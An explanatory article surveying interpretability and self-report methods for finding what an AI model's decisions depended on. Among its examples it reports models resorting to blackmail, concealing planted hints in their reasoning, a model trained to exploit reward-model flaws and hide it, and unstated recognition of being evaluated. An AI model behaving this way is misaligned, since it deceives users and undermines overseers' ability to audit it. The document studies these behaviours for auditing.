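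A deleted idea often came back a few sentences later, which hid its effect, much as a backup component hides the effect of switching off part of a network. The researchers therefore kept intervening until the idea stayed away, and counted the attempts. Sentences about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, taking roughly one to four attempts, and their absence made almost no difference to the outcome. Macar and colleagues measured this difference using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. These sentences scored about 0.001–0.003, while the difference between 18 and 11 urgent marks out of 20 comes to about 0.4.

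Sentences in which the model formed a plan, such as sending an email that threatened to expose the affair, mattered more. This is partly because Macar and colleagues calculated the effect using only the runs in which the deleted idea never returned, and a run in which the model never plans to blackmail anyone is unlikely to end in blackmail. The finding about self-preservation does not have this weakness, because a model can easily blackmail someone without writing about its survival. But that finding concerns the written sentences, and Macar and colleagues caution that a model's internal activity may not match what it writes.

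The researchers also compared ways of inserting a new thought, such as a doubt or an ethical concern. Sentences they wrote themselves or copied from other reasoning barely changed how often the model resorted to blackmail. These sentences often fitted badly, and the model ignored them or soon wrote over them. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had produced at that very point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail entirely. An investigator who used only handwritten edits might therefore conclude that the reasoning had little influence on the decision. However, a sentence from the model may also contain details that suit the situation, so its greater effect may not come from the doubt or concern alone.

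Resampling can show how a factor works when the reasoning never mentions it. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. For 40 questions on which the hint was effective, they picked reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They deleted the hint from the prompt, kept the first few sentences of the reasoning and let the model continue. The more sentences they kept, the more often the model reached the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for it. Models often begin to reconsider with the word "Wait", which appeared 30% less often when there was a hint.

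The result therefore depends on when the auditor removes the note. If the LLM has already written half a page under the note's influence, deleting the note from the letter will not change that half page. The auditor has to restart the model from the beginning to measure the full effect, and can restart it from later points, keeping the text written so far, to see how much of the effect that text already carries.

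Macar and colleagues applied the same idea to résumés from the collection that Karvonen and Marks used, with the small model Qwen3-8B. Sentences that called a candidate overqualified made the model more likely to reject them, as did some sentences that mentioned skills unrelated to the job, such as speaking Spanish. Although the résumés were identical, the model wrote certain kinds of sentences at different rates for Black women and white men. In a regression, these differences accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap in interview decisions, and the relationship was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés. The regression only relates the sentences to the decisions across runs, so the percentage is weaker evidence than the resampling. But it suggests that much of the effect of a candidate's race and gender came through reasoning that mentioned neither.

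## Can the model itself say what its decision depended on?

The family doctor who receives the hospital's decision can't delete the relative's note and rerun the model, but may be able to ask it why it marked the patient urgent. If the model is an LLM, it will nearly always give a fluent answer. People also readily explain their own choices, and psychologists have long studied how often those explanations are right.

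### People who name the wrong cause

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. No shopper gave position as a reason, and virtually all denied that it had mattered when interviewers asked about it directly.

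People also thought they had been influenced by things that had made no difference. Students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a baby drowns, either with or without a description of her messy crib. The description had no detectable effect on how moving they found the scene, yet 86% of those who had read the description thought it had increased the impact.

Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people answer such questions by judging what would plausibly have influenced them. Someone who explains why they enjoyed a party may just be thinking about why people enjoy parties. If so, an outsider's answers should be just as accurate. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with a job application in which five details varied, including the applicant's looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants rated her on four qualities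 and reported how much each detail had influenced each rating. Observers who had not read the application guessed how much each detail would influence the ratings. For intelligence, participants' reports correlated at 0.94 with the actual effects, and observers' guesses at 0.98. For likeability, sympathy and flexibility, participants' correlations were between −0.31 and 0.14, and observers' were about as low. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that even a highly accurate report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's.

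Their evidence has weaknesses, some of which they acknowledge. They chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also measured influence by comparing groups, which doesn't show what influenced any one person. Critics soon objected to some of the statistics, and a reanalysis of the job application study found that participants had some access to what had influenced them.

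More recent work suggests that people understand their own choices better than earlier studies implied. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes or films that differed in nine attributes, then report how much weight they had given each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the weights inferred from the same person's choices, with averages of 0.80 and 0.86 for homes and 0.57 for films. People were also more accurate than observers who had seen all their choices. They may know more about attributes they deliberately compare than about influences they never suspected, such as the position of an item on a table.

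*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) offers another defence of introspection, arguing that the stocking study's sceptical readers confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself. A shopper might correctly remember comparing the knit of two pairs without knowing that their position had affected the comparison. Even if this is right, it doesn't help the doctor, who is asking about the causes.

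LLMs learned to write explanations from human text, so they may well have picked up people's ideas about which causes are plausible. For example, a fever sounds like a better reason to mark a patient urgent than a letter from a worried relative. But researchers cannot use experiments on shoppers to determine how accurate a particular model's reports are. They can test the model directly by removing a factor from the same case and comparing what happens with the model's report, and they can train it to report more accurately.

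### Planted hints

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts containing text that suggested a particular answer. The text shifted the models' answers, but their chains of thought, the reasoning they wrote before answering, did not mention it, as *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts. Yanda Chen and colleagues followed in 2025 with *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), reports that the hint studies found that models used planted hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces. Some reasoning models wrote that they saw no hint while using one.

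Researchers disagree about what such an omission proves. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, in the résumé experiment by Macar and colleagues, the sentences calling a candidate overqualified described part of what led to the decision, though they mentioned neither race nor gender.

Another drawback of checking only for omissions is that a model could pass by mentioning every hint it saw. If the hospital's model credited the relative's note in every case, the doctor could not tell from its explanation whether the note had mattered in this one.

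### Crediting a suggestion only when it mattered

Zhou and colleagues test whether a model credits supplied information when, and only when, its answer depended on that information. They call this self-attribution. When a model gives the answer a user suggested, the user can't tell from the answer alone whether the model would have given it anyway. The answer is a second opinion if the model would have, but it adds no evidence if the model gave it only because of the suggestion.

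Eleven leading commercial models answered 1,708 questions, about half of them quiz questions and half about common misconceptions. Each question came once with a correct suggestion from the user and once with a wrong one. The prompt included an instruction to end with a line naming any supplied information the answer depended on, or "none". The removal test, which used four runs without the suggestion, showed which suggestions had influenced the answers. Another LLM judged whether each line credited the suggestion, and two human annotators agreed with its judgments on 98% and 94% of a sample.

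Balanced accuracy combines the two ways of being right:

balanced accuracy = ½ × [P(credited | influential) + P(not credited | not influential)].

GPT-5 mini credited 71% of influential suggestions, but also 65% of those that had made no difference, so it was right about only 35% of the second group. Its balanced accuracy is (0.71 + 0.35) / 2 = 0.53, barely better than guessing. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because influence was rare. Claude Opus 5.5 had only 126 influential cases among roughly 3,400 answers, so by always writing "none" it could have been right about 96% of the time, with a balanced accuracy of 0.50.

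| Model | Credited influential suggestions | Credited suggestions that made no difference | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

All eleven models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them credited influential suggestions in only 1–31% of cases. The other two, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5 mini, did so more often but also credited many suggestions that had made no difference. When the final line of an answer named nothing, a judge that read the full text found a disclosure elsewhere in at most 3% of influential cases.

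A model's score on one kind of information may be a poor guide to its score on another. When the answer appeared as an answer key in the system prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a balanced accuracy of 0.96, although it had credited only 8% of the user suggestions that influenced its answers. GPT-5 never credited the key, but the key influenced its answer in only eight cases.

### Training a model to report influence

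Zhou and colleagues also trained four smaller open models to make better reports, with a method called CREDIT. The model first answers training questions that come with extra information and writes an attribution line. The researchers then use the removal test to check whether the answer depended on that information. They rewrite the attribution line to match the result and leave the model's reasoning and answer unchanged. If the answer did depend on the information, the new line names it and adds "I would not have given this answer without it". Otherwise, the line says "none". Finally, they fine-tune the model, or train it further, on this small set of corrected responses.

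The training set contains at most two non-influential examples for each influential one, so always writing "none" is a poor strategy. The examples cover user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs such as search results, and answers from another AI. No person has to label the examples.

For Qwen3-8B, balanced accuracy on user suggestions rose from 0.49 to 0.86 on a test set of 105 quiz questions. The other three models reached 0.85–0.90. On the larger set of 1,708 questions, all four scored about 0.8, higher than any of the commercial models, which had received only instructions. When Zhou and colleagues randomly reassigned the corrected lines to other examples before training, balanced accuracy stayed at 0.50. The model therefore benefited from learning which information had mattered, not just from practice at writing the line.

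In another comparison, whenever a suggestion had been influential, they instead added a sentence to the model's reasoning saying that it was shaping the answer. After this training, the acknowledgements in the reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.74, but the attribution line in the final answer stayed at 0.50. Excluding the model's old attribution lines from the training examples made almost no difference, so those lines were not the reason the final answer failed to improve. A developer who read the reasoning might therefore learn of an influence that the answer did not disclose to the user.

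More careful instructions did not work as well as training. Zhou and colleagues told models without that training to name only information whose absence would have changed their answer. Qwen3-8B still named only about one in five of the suggestions that had influenced its answer, and Qwen3-14B named nearly half of the suggestions that had made no difference.

However, a simple rule that credits the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it can achieve much of CREDIT's score. This rule scores 0.76–0.89 because models seldom arrive at a suggested wrong answer on their own. But users can already see whether the answer agrees with them, so a better test includes only answers that do, where the rule scores exactly 0.50. Training raised Qwen3-8B's score on these answers from 0.49 to 0.77, a fairer measure of what users gain.

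The trained Qwen3-8B still made 339 errors in 2,121 cases, about one in six, across user suggestions and five other kinds of information. Both quiz examples from the removal test are among these errors. For J.R. Ewing, the model wrote "none" on the attribution line even though the user's suggestion had influenced its answer. It credited the user for the 32 Monopoly houses, where the suggestion had no influence. Annotators examined 50 errors like the Monopoly one, and in 48 of them the model had not needed the information it credited.

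The training carried over only partly to other kinds of information. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.75 for answers hidden in a question's metadata and from 0.68 to 0.79 for suggestions from users who claimed to be experts. It hardly changed for notes in the system prompt (0.62 to 0.63). The gains for metadata and claimed expertise also shrank when the researchers reworded the information.

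Training only on user suggestions reduced balanced accuracy for tool outputs from 0.72 to 0.53, because the model had learned to attribute its decisions either to the user or to nothing. Similarly, a hospital that trained its model to disclose only the influence of relatives' notes might make the model's reports about laboratory results less reliable.

An auditor who can run the model again is still better off doing so. Zhou and colleagues estimate that one extra run without the suggestion reproduces their influence labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97. They call this figure optimistic because the extra run was one of the four used to make each label. CREDIT is more useful to someone like the family doctor, who receives one answer and cannot run the model. Even then, "none" does not prove that the note had no influence.

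### Reporting several weights at once

A decision on a referral may depend on several factors to different degrees. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models could report how heavily they weighed each of five attributes. They set up 100 characters, each with a different kind of choice to make: Macbeth chose between flats, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. Each character had five randomly chosen weights between −100 and 100, and picked the option with the higher total

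w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅,

where xᵢ is the option's value on attribute i, such as ceiling height, and wᵢ is the weight of that attribute.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character without showing the models the weights. The models then made new choices for the characters, and the researchers used those choices to infer the weights the models were using. The inferred weights had correlations of 0.84 and 0.87 with the intended weights, so the training had largely worked. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to state the weights. The stated weights had correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 with the inferred weights.

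The models could not have worked out the weights from common sense, because the weights were random. Without the training on choices, the same models' reports correlated with those weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. The models also could not have inferred the weights from their own answers, because they never made choices and reported weights in the same conversation.

Plunkett and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the rest. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Reports also became more accurate for new characters whose preferences the researchers had never trained, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini.

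These results are encouraging, but a correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights (0.54²). Even a correlation of 0.74 accounts for only about 55%, so an individual reported weight could be far from the actual one. The reports also describe how a model makes a certain kind of choice. It would help the doctor to know that the model generally gives great weight to relatives' notes, but that would not establish whether removing the note would have changed this decision.

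### Naming the decisive input

Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, asked ten vision-language models, which take both text and images, about particular decisions. One task had 55 questions about driving scenes, each with six camera views split into two sets of three. Annotations marked which set contained the evidence for the answer. The models stated what they would have answered with each set alone, and the researchers inferred from this which set the models treated as decisive.

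When the models' statements identified only one set, it was the annotated one in 97.3% of cases. The researchers also gave the models each set alone to see which produced the original answer. When only one did, it was the annotated set in 86.9% of cases. The models' statements thus matched the location of the evidence better than their behaviour did. This makes the statements useful for finding the evidence, but the same result would also be expected if the models were naming the input that *ought* to matter. Javadov and colleagues caution that a model can name the annotated set even if its answer did not depend on it.

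The models did much worse when they had to predict the effect of missing information. In another task, they identified a film's genres from a plot summary and a poster. When shown only one of these, they predicted that seeing the other would change their answer for 9.6% of films, but it changed their answer for 70.1%. These figures are medians across the models and the two ways of withholding an input. Counting only larger differences in the list of genres lowered the second figure to 62.9%.

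The models' warnings that their information was insufficient were usually right. Adding the missing input changed the answer in a median of 77.6% of the cases with a warning, but the warning appeared in only 13.9% of the cases in which the answer changed. If the hospital's model behaved similarly, the doctor should take such a warning seriously, but should not assume from its absence that the letter was sufficient.

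### Access or inference?

A model could correctly report what its decision depended on in at least two ways. It might use information about its own internal activity that an outsider who saw only the letter would lack, which philosophers call privileged access. Or it might infer the answer from the letter and from what it has learned about how such models behave. The difference matters when someone relies on reports that nobody has checked, because a model that infers what is plausible will often be right about a fever but wrong about a name on a résumé. Auditors most need help finding unexpected influences like the name.

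Some of a model's apparent successes at describing itself need no privileged access to its own workings. For example, Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan reported that a model could correctly identify its own temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects its choice of words, after writing a sentence. But in later tests described in *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a model generally reported a high temperature after a request for a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a request for a "factual" sentence, across the range of actual settings, which anyone could have guessed from the prompt.

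*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort, 2026) compared models' predictions of their own behaviour, such as whether they would give in to pushback or lie under pressure, with what they did. The correlation was only 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items, but their answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their behaviour just as well, at 0.28. Asking the models about themselves mainly made the predictions more flattering.

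There is also evidence that models know things about themselves that others do not. Felix Binder and colleagues found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than other models trained to predict it. However, a model could do this by working out its answer and then describing it, without knowing what the answer depended on. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the advantage to a model's access to its own learned abstractions, but finds no proof of explicit awareness of how it processes information.

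The weights in Plunkett and colleagues' experiment were random, so the models' reports of them are harder to explain as guesses from general knowledge. But training on the choices may also have taught the models to describe the preferences behind them. Similarly, a clinician who has learned to give great weight to fever can state that rule without observing how she reached today's decision. Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether their models were introspecting.

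In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. First, the model's report must depend on its internal states in a way that nobody could recover from the input alone. Second, the report must come from a representation *about* those states. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number exceeded a threshold might always be right, but it would meet only the first condition. Such a program could satisfy an auditor if it was reliable. The second condition matters more to someone who wants to know whether the model has a form of self-awareness.

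Singh and colleagues found that even the first condition often fails. In one experiment they re-examined, a model read a statement that contradicted what it had learned, for instance that the capital of France is Rome rather than Paris. Llama 3 70B had to predict, on a three-level scale, how strongly the learned fact and the contradicting one each showed up in its internal activity. It was right 46% of the time for the learned fact and 54% for the contradicting one. A simple classifier that received only the model's initial numerical codes for the two names, such as "Paris" and "Rome", was right 49% and 57% of the time. The classifier had no information about the conflict inside the model, so the model may have made its predictions without using such information either.

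Researchers can also alter a model's activations without changing its input, so that the text contains no clue to the change. In an experiment by Jack Lindsey, Claude models could sometimes detect when a researcher had added a pattern representing a concept to their activations. Singh and colleagues reproduced this with open models and added a control in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with the concept, but its activations were left unchanged. The models often reported an intervention on their activations in this control too. Even when "textual manipulation" was one of the possible answers, they could not reliably distinguish the two cases. They may have noticed only that something was unusual. As Singh and colleagues stress, this does not show that models cannot introspect.

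Nisbett and Wilson's test, which compares self-reports with an observer's judgments, can be applied to Zhou and colleagues' results. Among answers that adopted the user's suggestion, a classifier given only the question and the suggested answer ranked a case where the suggestion was influential above one where it was not 78% of the time. Adding the trained model's attribution line raised this to 87%, so the line contained information that this observer lacked. But when the classifier was also told whether the suggestion was correct, it reached 91% without the line, and adding the line raised this by only about 3 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues accordingly claim that their models make accurate attributions, not that they introspect.

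A stronger test would use factors whose effects nobody could guess and a better-informed observer, such as another model trained on the same influence labels. The hospital could train two copies of its model, one to respond to relatives' notes and one to ignore them, and ask both about the same letter. An observer who saw only the letter could not tell which copy had depended on the note. If each copy correctly reported whether it had, the reports would reflect something about the copies themselves. But the reports might still come from knowledge of a learned rule, as with the clinician.

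*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) argues that accurate reports alone often cannot establish whether a model is introspecting, and that researchers also need evidence from inside the model that the report and the behaviour share a cause. For the referral, they could look for the internal activity through which the note affects the decision and suppress it without changing the letter. If the decision then changed to routine but the model still said it depended on the note, the model probably inferred its report from the letter.

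## Can the reasons be read from the model's internal activity?

An auditor who has the referral model's weights can record its activations as it decides and try to learn what they represent, without tracing how each one arose. The activations might represent facts in the letter, such as the relative's worry, or conclusions that aren't in it, such as that the family is likely to complain. Anything the auditor finds could have influenced the decision, but the model may represent a fact without using it.

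### Probes and steering

A probe is a simple formula for detecting one fact from a model's activations. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), a paper on verifying explanations of activations, defines it as a freshly fitted linear decoder. The auditor could run the model on 1,000 letters, half of them with a relative's note, and record one layer's activations for each letter as a list of numbers, h. The auditor would then try to fit weights w and a constant b so that w · h + b is positive when there is a note and negative when there isn't. If the formula also works on new letters, that layer contains information about whether a relative has written.

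A probe may detect a factor in a layer's activity even if the model doesn't use that factor in its decision. Suppose the layer produces only two numbers. A fever sets the first to 1, a note sets the second to 1, and later layers compute the score for "urgent" as three times the first number. A probe can detect the note perfectly from the second number, but the note has no effect on the score.

To find out whether the model uses the information, the auditor has to change it inside the model. Steering does this by adding a chosen list of numbers v to the activations while the model runs:

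h → h + αv,

where α sets the strength. In the two-number model, adding (0, 1) leaves the score as it was, and adding (1, 0) raises it by 3.

Researchers often obtain v by subtracting the average activations on one set of inputs from those on another, and a poor choice of inputs can make the test misleading. In the hospital's earlier figures, 80% of patients with a note had a fever, compared with 30% of the others. The difference between the two groups' averages is (0.5, 1). Adding this vector raises the score by 1.5, so the note seems to matter, although the whole effect comes from the fever. If the auditor instead compares each letter with a copy that lacks only the note, the difference is (0, 1), and steering correctly shows no effect.

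Strong steering can also make a model respond to something that played no part in the original decision. Ablation is closer to the removal test because it removes the information from the activations, but other parts of the network may compensate and hide the effect.

### From activations to text and back

An auditor can build a probe only for a factor that somebody has already thought of. The natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published in May 2026, does not have this restriction. It takes the activation from one layer at one position in the text and describes it in four or five short passages of English.

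An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt asking for a description, with the activation inserted where the numerical code for a word would normally go. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its error, and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

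FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h is the real activation, ĥ the reconstruction and h̄ the average activation. If always guessing the average gives a mean squared error of 1.0 and the NLA's error is 0.3, the FVE is 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6–0.8.

Unmodified copies of the model produce nonsense when they receive an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read snippets of text and list what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each. They first trained both parts on these lists, which gave an FVE of 0.3–0.4. They then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from the style of the lists.

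This procedure doesn't require the descriptions to be true. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "the patient is a sailor" whenever a letter contained a relative's note. The reconstructor could learn which activation goes with "sailor", and training would reward both. Šekrst and Geld's central objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) is that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does.

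*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and Turner which suggests that the danger is real. They trained NLAs for a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and varied only the descriptions used in the first stage. During later training, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% when those descriptions were plausible, and rose only from 0.08% to 0.7% when they were implausible. Yet reconstruction accuracy was similar despite the different starting points.

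Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions convey information in five settings where they knew the answer. Scores improved with training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only a little. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, went from 83% to 86% on one set of classification questions. An LLM that only read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so they show that the descriptions became more informative but not that an NLA is needed to get the information. The researchers also looked for a private code between the NLA's two parts. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely harmed the reconstruction, which counts against a code that relies on exact wording, although a code word such as "sailor" would survive translation.

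A harder test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. For example, the model put chocolate in every recipe. An AI auditor had to find the motive behind dozens of such habits. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), when the auditor could not search the model's training data, it succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% with other interpretability tools.

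### The even number

In one case study by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 never mentioned a contextual factor that affected its answer. A user asked for a random odd integer between 0 and 100, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded only even numbers. The model answered 42, and on repeated runs it almost always chose an even number. Without the formula it always chose an odd one, so the removal test had already shown that the answer depended on the formula.

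The NLA's descriptions indicated that the model knew even numbers earned a reward, suspected a test of its alignment, and had not yet settled on odd or even. The researchers took the descriptions from the end of the formula, where the reward information was strong, and changed "reward" to "penalty". They then passed both versions through the reconstructor R and used the difference for steering:

Δ = R(edited text) − R(original text), h → h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖.

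They averaged Δ over five descriptions, added it at that one position, and repeated the procedure ten times. The model became much more likely to answer with an odd number, as the user had asked. Steering in a random direction had less effect.

In an earlier experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a model that was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit" and changed the description to refer to a mouse. Steering succeeded about half the time, but the result was less conclusive because the edited text contained the word "mouse" and might simply have made that word more likely. The edit from "reward" to "penalty" didn't mention odd or even numbers. They see this as evidence that the description captured what the model believed about its situation before it chose a number.

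Šekrst and Geld accept that the internal state affects the choice, but argue that it need not be a belief. The model may respond to the added numbers as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. The experiment also tests the edit more directly than it tests the original description, because adding a direction that means "penalised, not rewarded" might change the answer whatever the activation had represented before. The behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

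### Influences that nobody had listed

NLAs are most useful when investigators don't know what to test. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one Russian case, the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model took the user to be a native Russian speaker well before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions kept mentioning the language the model would switch to and rarely mentioned others. This made Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

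An auditor listing details to delete would have been unlikely to include "signs that the user is secretly Russian". However, the descriptions gave only the model's apparent conclusion about the user and did not identify which words in the prompt led to it.

In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that, and an attribution graph supported this. References to deception appeared only when the model gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

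Signs of being tested are a factor that models often don't mention. On a test of destructive actions during coding, the descriptions indicated that Opus 4.6 recognised an evaluation in 16% of cases, although it never wrote this. Anthropic reports 26% for a well-known programming benchmark and less than 1% for ordinary conversations. The measured rate rose when researchers steered the model towards recognising tests and fell when they steered it away. It also tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic.

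Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing artificial prompts or the format of a benchmark would change in the same way. A model may also recognise a programming benchmark and still write exactly the code it would have written for a customer. To show that recognition affects behaviour, researchers have to suppress it and observe a change, as they did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### How much of the text is invented?

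In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), Lek, Xia and colleagues checked the claims in NLA descriptions against the text the model had read. For the four open-model NLAs Anthropic released, the text contradicted or failed to support 76–93% of the claims. For example, one source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description contained the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. When Lek and colleagues trained three NLAs themselves, confabulation increased as reconstruction improved.

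The descriptions were still informative. Another LLM that saw only the description answered 79–86% of classification questions correctly and picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Lek and colleagues also point out that they measured whether the source text supported the descriptions, not whether the descriptions were accurate about the model. A statement that the model expected the family to complain could be true of the model even if the letter did not support it, but this does not excuse the invented names.

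Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge the problem and respond mainly with advice on how to read the output. They found that false claims were usually related to the text. For instance, a description of a passage about Korean royal records named a historical source that the passage did not mention. Claims were more often correct when they concerned the general theme rather than details, or when they recurred at several positions. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too unreliable to judge a single claim. In the Claude NLAs, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. The team therefore reads descriptions for recurring themes and checks its findings with other methods.

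This is sensible advice, but they established these patterns for claims about the text, which anyone can check. Nobody knows whether the patterns also hold for claims about the model's reasoning. The verbalizer is itself an LLM, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recognise that it might draw conclusions that the activation does not contain. For example, it might detect a sick elderly patient and add a worried family because the two often go together.

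Better training can reduce the errors. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final training stage in which an LLM rewarded claims that the text confirmed and penalised claims that it contradicted, which made the claims substantially more accurate. When they used these rewards throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. Lek and colleagues instead had the reconstructor use the description to remove noise from a copy of the activation. This kept most of the gain in useful information and limited the increase in confabulation.

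### Asking the activations a question

An activation oracle is an LLM that takes another model's activations together with a question and answers in ordinary language. The auditor could ask, "Does the model think the patient is in danger?" *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained oracles on about a million examples. Each example required the oracle to answer a question about a system prompt that the model had received, answer a yes-or-no question about a text, or predict the words before or after the activations.

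The oracle was tested on models trained to keep secrets, though its own training had included no activations from such models. One group of models gave hints about a word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of examining the models' internals. Other models followed instructions that they had been trained not to reveal. For these, the oracle was right 59% of the time, compared with 52%.

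The oracles often guess wrong, and because they were not trained to express uncertainty, they answer even when they have little evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift the scores of their own oracles by 10%. A question can also suggest its answer. An oracle asked whether the model took the user to be Russian might say yes because that sounds plausible, whereas an NLA receives no such clue.

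An oracle may reconstruct the input text from the activations and then answer from that text, a subtler problem that *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) investigates. If the oracle reports that a relative is worried, the auditor may have learned only what the letter says. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) adds that this possibility makes oracles hard to evaluate. The secret-word test largely avoids the problem because the word is not in the prompt.

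### The words a model is ready to use

The Jacobian lens turns an activation into a ranked list of words. Anthropic researchers describe it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, which here records how much each number in the network's final layer changes when a number in an earlier layer changes slightly. The researchers average these tables over 1,000 prompts and many positions in each:

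J = E[∂h_final / ∂h].

Multiplying an activation h by J estimates the activation's typical effect on the final layer. The model's usual output step then converts that estimate into a score for every word in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those the activation generally makes the model more likely to write, now or later.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about a painting while following an instruction to work out 3² − 2 silently. The lens showed "nine" at one layer and "seven" at a later one, though the model wrote neither word. In another example, the model had to think of a sport, and the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model named it. When the researchers replaced the "Soccer" component of the activations with an equal amount of "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

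They then separated the activations for a concept into the part that the lens can express in a few words and the rest. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation, but swapping it put the new answer among the model's top five in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest did so in only 5%. The rest therefore had almost no effect on which concept the model named, but it can matter in other ways. *J-Space*, an explainer published on Hugging Face, describes an intervention that stopped a model from reporting that a text was in Spanish but did not disrupt its automatic processing of the language. A name on a résumé might influence a decision through such automatic processing and never appear in the lens.

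In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". Removing the corresponding components could lead to new harmful behaviour, which is evidence that the model was using those components.

The lens works best for concepts that have a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and its results are mostly unreadable in about the first third of the layers. *R-lens* changes how the slopes are calculated, which makes early layers clearer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) added this change to an improved version called the J++ lens. The J++ lens also groups similar activations, calculates a separate table for each group, learns to discard groups that give poor results, and filters out spurious words. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either predecessor. The original lens may be of little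 use on small, old models. *J-Lens* reports that on two versions of GPT-2, the original lens did worse at 33 of 34 layers than a simpler method that skips the Jacobian.

### From content to decision

With any of these tools, an investigator normally has to infer that a factor changed the decision. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether an investigator could do so from the tools' output. They first collected examples of unexpected behaviour and edited the prompts to find the causes. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a small function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

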